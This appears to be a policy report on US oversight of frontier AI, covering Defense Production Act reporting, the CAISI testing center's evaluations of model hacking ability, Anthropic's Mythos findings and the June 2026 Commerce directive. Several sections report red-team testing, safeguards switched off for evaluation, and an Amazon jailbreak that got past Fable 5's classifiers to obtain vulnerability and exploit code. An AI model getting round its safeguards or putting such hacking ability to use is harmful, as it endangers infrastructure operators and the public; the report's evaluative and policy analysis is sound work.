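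Commerce has long used section 705 to survey defense suppliers. The dispute was over whether Commerce could also use it to make AI developers report every quarter, with no end date, on the dangers of their products.

The bureau argued that the defense industry would need advanced AI models, since makers of tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI. The government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. The bureau justified collecting results on dangerous capabilities by arguing that adversaries might use the models to attack the country, so officials needed to know what the models could do to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

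Bullock thought the law supported the bureau's position. Nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion, and Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" over the years to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well outside weapons production, such as getting natural gas to California during its energy crisis in 2000–2001. The bureau had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. Bullock also quotes James Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", but who expected that using it on AI companies would be controversial.

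The Hill's opinion article *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* accused Biden of turning a law meant to prevent wartime shortages into a regulatory scheme without any input from Congress. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, objected more to inconsistency than to the legal basis. She said Biden had used emergency powers on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for making computer chips, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

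Concerns about the Act predate the reporting requirement and extend beyond it. President George H. W. Bush warned in 1992 that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) calls the whole law a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

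*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) makes a more detailed legal argument. Ball and Frazier describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act, and think its power to gather information is meant for finding weak points in supply chains. On this reading, a standing duty to report AI dangers gives a minor provision a major role. But they were mainly arguing against a different plan, under which the government would examine models before their release. Section 705 is far better suited to making a company answer questions than to making it hand over its model, which is a much bigger demand.

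The government probably had the stronger case on the reporting duty. Section 705 is worded broadly, and surveying at most 15 companies is a fairly modest use of it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording, but this power was not vast. The weak point in the government's case was the survey's purpose, because the information has to help administer the Act. If Commerce had started using test results to decide which models were safe enough to release, it would have been much harder to call the survey a study of industrial capacity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Act among the promising tools, but concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

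No court ruled on the question. Bullock thought that only a company subject to the rule could realistically sue, and the leading developers did not seem inclined to. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to compulsory reporting itself. In its comments, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted the bureau to request only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers.

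Biden's use of the Defense Production Act still matters as a precedent. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that the 2023 order made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But he thought Hegseth probably meant to use Title I, which would be far more coercive than the reporting requirement that Republicans had called overreach.

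### Where a reported result could have gone

Section 4.2 listed protecting critical infrastructure as one reason for the reporting requirement, but it set up no process for Commerce to pass the results to the agencies responsible for that protection. Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence when it set the reporting thresholds, but it did not have to consult DHS, CISA's parent department.

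Officials could probably have shared results within the government. The bureau carries out industrial surveys at the request of other agencies, including DHS, so an agency that knew what to ask for might have got the results. But the proposed rule did not entitle any other agency to the answers or require the bureau to pass on an urgent finding. Someone in an export control office would have had to realize that Alder's break-in results mattered to the power grid, and then call CISA or the Department of Energy. It is not public whether anyone made such a call about a real model.

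Millbrook Electric would have been even less likely to hear about the results. The Act's confidentiality provision would have barred the bureau from showing the utility Alder's results without a determination by the president. The bureau might have been able to issue a general warning that left out the company's information, but the proposal did not mention warnings.

A quarterly report would in any case have been much too slow for disclosing the flaw in Millbrook's remote-access software. Alder's developer could have told the software's maker or CISA on the day it found the flaw. The proposed rule would have neither required nor prevented this.

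Ball and Frazier describe a faster route that they think existing law allows. Developers would voluntarily submit new models to Commerce's testing center a few weeks before release, and the center would alert CISA if a model put infrastructure at risk. If CISA's director then found that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use an existing federal fund to help public and private organizations find their vulnerabilities and protect their networks. Commerce could have alerted CISA in the same way about the reports that the 2023 order required. Ball and Frazier's route depends on developers agreeing to take part, which is the one step the order made compulsory.

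## The Commerce Department's testing center and its agreements with developers

The testing center in Ball and Frazier's plan already exists as a small office in NIST, and it has had three names since 2023. Several developers let the center test their models before release. Its staff run the tests themselves, whereas the bureau that ran the 2024 survey could only read what companies sent. But developers take part voluntarily, and their agreements do not appear to let the center delay a release. In June 2026, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its evaluations, although it has since published several on Chinese models.

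### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110. The institute worked mainly on the dangers of advanced models. According to NIST, it drafted guidelines and worked with its British counterpart to test models before their release.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new mandate that put more weight on international competition. When NIST published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it explained that CAISI had to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI, the spread of foreign systems, and any security flaws or foreign influence that might come with them. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial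 AI. These jobs can conflict, since a company may stop volunteering its models if the tests embarrass it.

By late October 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order required agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The new name probably reflects that order more than any change in the center's work.

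### How a voluntary testing agreement works

The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said those partnerships were ongoing. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

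Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model, signs such an agreement. Before the release, the developer lets the center's testers send tasks to Alder, probably through a cloud service, so the weights never leave the company's control. The developer may also reduce or remove the safeguards, as developers often do for these tests, because a filter that blocked the task would prevent the testers from learning whether Alder can break into a network.

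A company can easily switch off the filters and monitoring around a model, but the refusals it trained into the model remain. For a July 2026 report, CAISI measured the abilities of American models with the filters off but the trained refusals in place. Scores from such tests may understate what someone could do with a stolen model after removing both safeguards.

Testers from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from across the government also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. When the institute set it up in November 2024, its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, including the NSA and CISA, and from the National Institutes of Health. The initial members did not include the Treasury or the Environmental Protection Agency, the lead agencies for banks and water.

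The center then shares its findings with the developer. If its testers found wording that almost always gets past Alder's refusals, the developer could fix the weakness before release. It could also release Alder on schedule and fix the weakness later, because the agreements rely on what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results or cover all frontier developers. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements does not mention a minimum testing period, a power to delay releases, or a duty to warn infrastructure operators. It also does not mention any duty for developers to hand over their own test results, which the 2023 order had required.

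The center also signs separate research agreements. Under one, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, worked with the center on 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. The government chose the subject. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models and found they usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

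### What a published evaluation contains

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run it on their own machines, so the center needed no agreement to test it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software, science, mathematics and security, but two sets of hacking tasks matter most for infrastructure.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which tests AI models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each vulnerability, the model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the official fix, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Testers check for 16 signs of progress, from reproducing a crash to running whatever code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of these signs that the model shows across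 all the tasks.

The other set, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking course platform at Arizona State University. They are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player typically breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve hidden text. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | Hacking puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
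| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | not tested | 32 (estimated from some of the puzzles) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 |

The standard errors are about one percentage point for ExploitBench and three for the puzzles. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

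To make comparisons like this one, CAISI combines many tests using a method from school examinations. Each model gets an ability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the levels that best fit the results. CAISI's charts scale these levels so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In a May 2026 evaluation across five subjects, CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

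The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building browser attacks but behind it on the puzzles, so an official comparing their hacking ability would need to specify the kind of hacking.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten of the ExploitBench tasks, so its refusals seem to depend on how blatant a request is. People who run their own copy of the model can remove these safeguards.

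In the second evaluation, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release. Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

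| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not stated as a single figure |
| V8 flaws that let the model run any code it chose | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in the network attack (32 steps) | step 11 | step 17 | 28.5 steps |
| Complete network attacks | not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

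Small differences between these numbers mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench here and 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report, possibly because the set-up differed. Set-up can affect scores, as in the GLM-5.2 tests, where mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If Kimi K3 succeeds once in ten tries, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

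### What a utility can learn from the scores

ExploitBench scores matter to Millbrook Electric, the invented utility, because attackers often have the same materials as the model in the test. When a company publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. As scores rise, more people will be able to attack Millbrook while it waits for a planned shutdown to install the fix. This is a good reason to shorten the wait or disconnect the affected equipment in the meantime.

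The score is a weaker guide to the danger in Millbrook's substations, because V8 is browser software and a model that attacks it well may do better or worse against industrial controllers. The simulated network imitates a corporate network, so the test covers at most the first half of Alder's route to the circuit breakers.

The network test also starts with the attacker already inside and no one defending the network. The model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Some small utilities probably fit that description. If nobody at Millbrook checks security alerts over the weekend, for example, its network is similar to the simulated one in that respect.

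The most useful finding for planning may be how quickly free models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. When operators read that a restricted model can do something alarming, they should probably expect a downloadable model to do it within about half a year.

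Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, supports this estimate. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete attacks without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do so. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking in an assessment published on September 17.

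### The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The order, which the president had signed a week earlier, gave the NSA a leading part in a new classified test of AI models' hacking ability. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

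CAISI could continue to test models and share the results within the government. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House did not address this complaint directly. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

In a letter of June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and accepted that advanced models raised serious security problems, but argued that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

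The center released its findings on GLM-5.2 on July 17 (NIST, 2026), and its assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. In November it issued guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. On November 24 it requested comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Good measurements of uplift could supply some of the missing evidence on how likely AI-assisted attacks are.

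All three assessments concern Chinese models. The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it after complaints like Budd's. CAISI had published little about American models even before June. It had done more than 40 evaluations but released only a handful of public reports, and those that NIST lists from the CAISI period focus on Chinese models and include American ones for comparison.

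Those comparisons make the policy look inconsistent. The July report on GLM-5.2 gave scores for Mythos Preview with its filters off, even though worry about Mythos had helped cause the pause. If the scores were safe to publish as a benchmark for a Chinese model, it's hard to see why they would be dangerous in a report about Mythos.

### The dispute over independence

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), attributes this to two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It also states that the center had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, given the assessments of Chinese models and Scale's chemistry test, although full public reports on American models are missing.

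The center is in a weak position. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Other staff have also left. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think direct access to the White House could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because a better-funded center could run longer tests but would also have more to lose by reporting unwelcome findings.

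The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that the president had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology. This does not explain who decides what the center may publish.

The center has never had much formal independence. Lutnick was able to rename it and change its mandate in 2025, and in May 2026 NIST described it as working under his direction. But a formal line of command at least makes it clear who is responsible for a decision. If a White House aide informally asked for a change to a report on Alder, Congress might have trouble finding out about the request or who made it.

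### How much needs to be secret

Some test results, such as a working attack on Millbrook's remote-access software or the wording that defeats Alder's safeguards, should stay private until someone has fixed the weakness. Classified test results may also reveal what American intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers.

Another reason to keep test questions private is that models can learn from widely distributed tests, after which a high score may reflect only familiarity with the answers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave FedScoop this reason for withholding the chemistry questions. CAISI's programming test is also private, but the center publishes the scores.

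Whether to publish scores for American models is a harder question. The case for secrecy is strongest before a model is released. Foreign intelligence services would learn from a high hacking score which company's weights were most worth stealing, and early publication could also expose a company's plans to competitors. These concerns weaken after release, when outsiders can run many of the same tests, such as the public ExploitBench. Attackers also cannot learn how to write an exploit from a percentage score.

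Independent testers can correct a developer's account of its own model. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests in advance and included some private ones, estimated the gap at about eight months. American companies also choose which results to publicize, so a bank deciding how urgently to improve its defenses would benefit from a similar check on their claims.

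The Associated Press compared the center's work with government crash tests, whose results help buyers and lead to national safety standards. The comparison is a good argument for publishing the center's scores, but it has limits, because publishing an exploit can help someone attack a substation and crash results carry no similar risk.

Secrecy and political control are also worse together than separately, because together they leave a utility with little way to tell whether someone softened a reassuring result. If the center published its methods and scores, outsiders could repeat some of the tests and notice a result that looked wrong, even if the center answered to the White House. The British institute's similar findings on GLM-5.2 already provide this kind of check. People would also have at least some reason to trust the center's private advice if it kept its results secret but was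 well protected from political pressure.

The best policy would probably be to publish scores, methods and limits soon after a model's release, but keep the attacks and private questions secret. The secrecy wouldn't hurt Millbrook, which needs the fix for its remote-access software, not the exploit.

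## Claude Mythos: from a developer's test results to a government suspension order

The Commerce Department's center rarely publishes full test results for American models, but developers sometimes publish their own. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in software that much of the world relies on. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, then in June released a successor to the public with safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut the successor down for every customer. The order lasted 18 days, and officials have explained little of the evidence behind it.

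### What Anthropic's tests found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came out on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model. It reports tests of how well the model could find vulnerabilities and build exploits, which are working attacks that use a vulnerability. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them.

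The testers looked for flaws that nobody knew about, which the model could not have memorized. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, and another copy then filtered out trivial reports.

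The testers also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed them. When the testers asked both models to turn these flaws into exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Another comparison used about 1,000 open-source projects. The testers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters a program, and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. At level five, an attacker controls what the program does next. The highest level Opus 4.6 reached was three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five in ten programs that had all the latest fixes.

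Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate, but each run is cheap. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000, or under $20 a run. At a similar cost per run, each of the ten takeovers would have cost less than $14,000. The OpenBSD search turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over a network, along with several dozen other findings.

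Mythos Preview also reduces the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. This may be the most important finding for estimating the likelihoods missing from the 2024 sector assessments, because the skill required affects how many people could carry out an attack.

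The total number of flaws is harder to check. Anthropic reported thousands of serious ones, but more than 99 percent still had no fix, so it could not describe them. It paid outside experts to review 198 of the reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. From this, Anthropic estimated that the model had found over a thousand critical flaws. But it sent the experts the reports that looked most serious, so the 198 may not represent the rest. It also published digital fingerprints of some findings it had not disclosed, so it could later prove it had them in April.

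### What outside testers found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), largely supports Anthropic's account. The model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

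Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology. This failure offers utilities little reassurance, because the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the simulation did not test what it could do to the controllers.

About a month after the launch, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No one was defending either target. With so few attempts, the improvement on the company network could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. By the end of May, an official who had read only the April evaluation would have had an outdated picture of the danger to power and water systems.

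Mozilla perhaps had the best evidence on whether the flaws were real, because it had to fix them. A scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in one version of Firefox. Mythos then identified 271 vulnerabilities in a later version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*.

### From 50 partners to 200

Anthropic didn't put Mythos Preview on general sale, but set up a program that its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as an attempt to use the model for defense before similar abilities spread. The 11 outside launch partners were mostly technology companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them, and none was a utility company. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

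By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join the original 50 or so. The new partners included power, water, healthcare and communications organizations, and each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

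Millbrook Electric, the hypothetical utility with half a million customers, would probably be too small to qualify by that standard, but the maker of its remote-access software might qualify because many utilities use the same product. Rationing access this way is sensible, since one fix by the maker protects everyone who installs it. However, Millbrook gets no help with flaws in how it set up its own network. Anthropic also acknowledged that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, since partners now had more than they could easily verify, report and fix.

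### What officials knew in the spring

Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities before any outside release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the company also briefed CISA and NIST. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly confirmed that the administration knew about the model and said the company's position was that "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026)).

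Agencies' access to the model was much less even. On April 21, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview and that CAISI was reportedly testing it, but that CISA did not have it. The Treasury was still negotiating for access. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave House committee staff classified briefings that covered the threat to poorly funded infrastructure sectors, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

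CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the announcement. An official quoted anonymously in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) said the White House cyber office had still not told the agency how to use the model. With only a briefing, CISA can warn operators in general terms, but it needs the model and people to run it to find out whether Mythos Preview can break the products that small utilities depend on. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff.

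The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after their dispute over military uses, but the White House was negotiating to use Mythos Preview in other agencies (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)).

None of the April findings obliged anyone to do anything. Anthropic had chosen to test the model, restrict it and brief officials.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

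On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for the Glasswing partners.

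The danger from Fable 5 therefore depended on how easily someone could jailbreak it, which means getting around its safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities and earn them a reward. None found one, but UK AISI made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

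### The June 12 directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary early access.

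The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It turned off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

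Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 12 quotes an administration official as saying that another company's claim of a jailbreak had alarmed the administration. The official added that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

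The reported weakness does not fully explain what the directive covered. Partners already had Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards, so they did not need a jailbreak. The directive also left out Mythos Preview, which vetted partners in several countries could still use and which Anthropic considered nearly as strong as Mythos 5. If officials feared what foreign partners might do with such abilities, it's hard to see why they restricted Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview. The omission limited the harm to defenders, including CISA, which had just received Mythos Preview.

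### Was the weakness serious?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code.

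This argument is strong on what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about the technique. Suppose a certain wording gets Alder, the invented model, to point out a flaw that any older model could have found. That finding is harmless, but an official would still want to know whether the same wording would get Alder to help break into Millbrook's circuit breakers, which older models can't do. To find out, someone would have to try the wording on tasks that only Alder can manage.

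Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. It said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had unblocked only requests within that margin. That is plausible and fits the fact that weaker models could do the same work. But the company's announcement does not include results from trying the technique on harder tasks, which would have been the most convincing evidence.

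The government has offered even less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear which evaluation justified the order, and CAISI has not published a full report that could clarify this.

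More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to withdraw the directive, according to SecurityWeek. They thought the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

The administration could reasonably respond that the stakes had changed since April. Fable 5 was available to anyone, so a jailbreak that later turned out to be broad could have given criminals everywhere access to Mythos-level hacking. A short pause to check might have been justified, even on weak evidence. But this reasoning supports asking Anthropic for the missing tests and setting a deadline. It could be true both that the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, as the company complained, and that Anthropic did not take the concerns seriously, as the administration told Axios.

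The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The public evidence does not settle how many kinds of attack it helps with.

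### How lawmakers reacted

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue. He also warned against putting American companies and infrastructure defenders at a disadvantage, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. The committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, called the approach ad hoc and accused the White House of leaving decisions to political appointees instead of experts. Senator Angus King, an independent, was skeptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, wanted a briefing before he took a position.

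On June 18, after the directive, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other models could do the same things and whether Commerce had judged those models by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether the company had had a chance to fix it.

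### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one nearly this broad.

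According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two sources of authority. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that covers cases of unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

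The biggest legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. If a Canadian engineer at Millbrook sends Alder a question, she receives an answer, but Alder's weights never leave the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

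Because the engineer is in the United States, Commerce would have to show that the developer had "released" technology to her. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this hard to support, but addresses the counterargument that access might eventually give away the technology because a foreign company could train its own model on the model's answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that the rules already allow a similar risk. People can work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, but giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program does not count as a release.

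Another problem is that the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, yet the directive covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians. Mayer Brown's lawyers found that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

Kessler testified that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. That may be right under the military intelligence rule, but the House members had asked about a different requirement, the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act's provisions on emerging technologies.

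Some lawyers were more sympathetic. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that it is prudent to stop a possible leak before arguing about the details. An early Lawfare analysis, written before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least "facially plausible".

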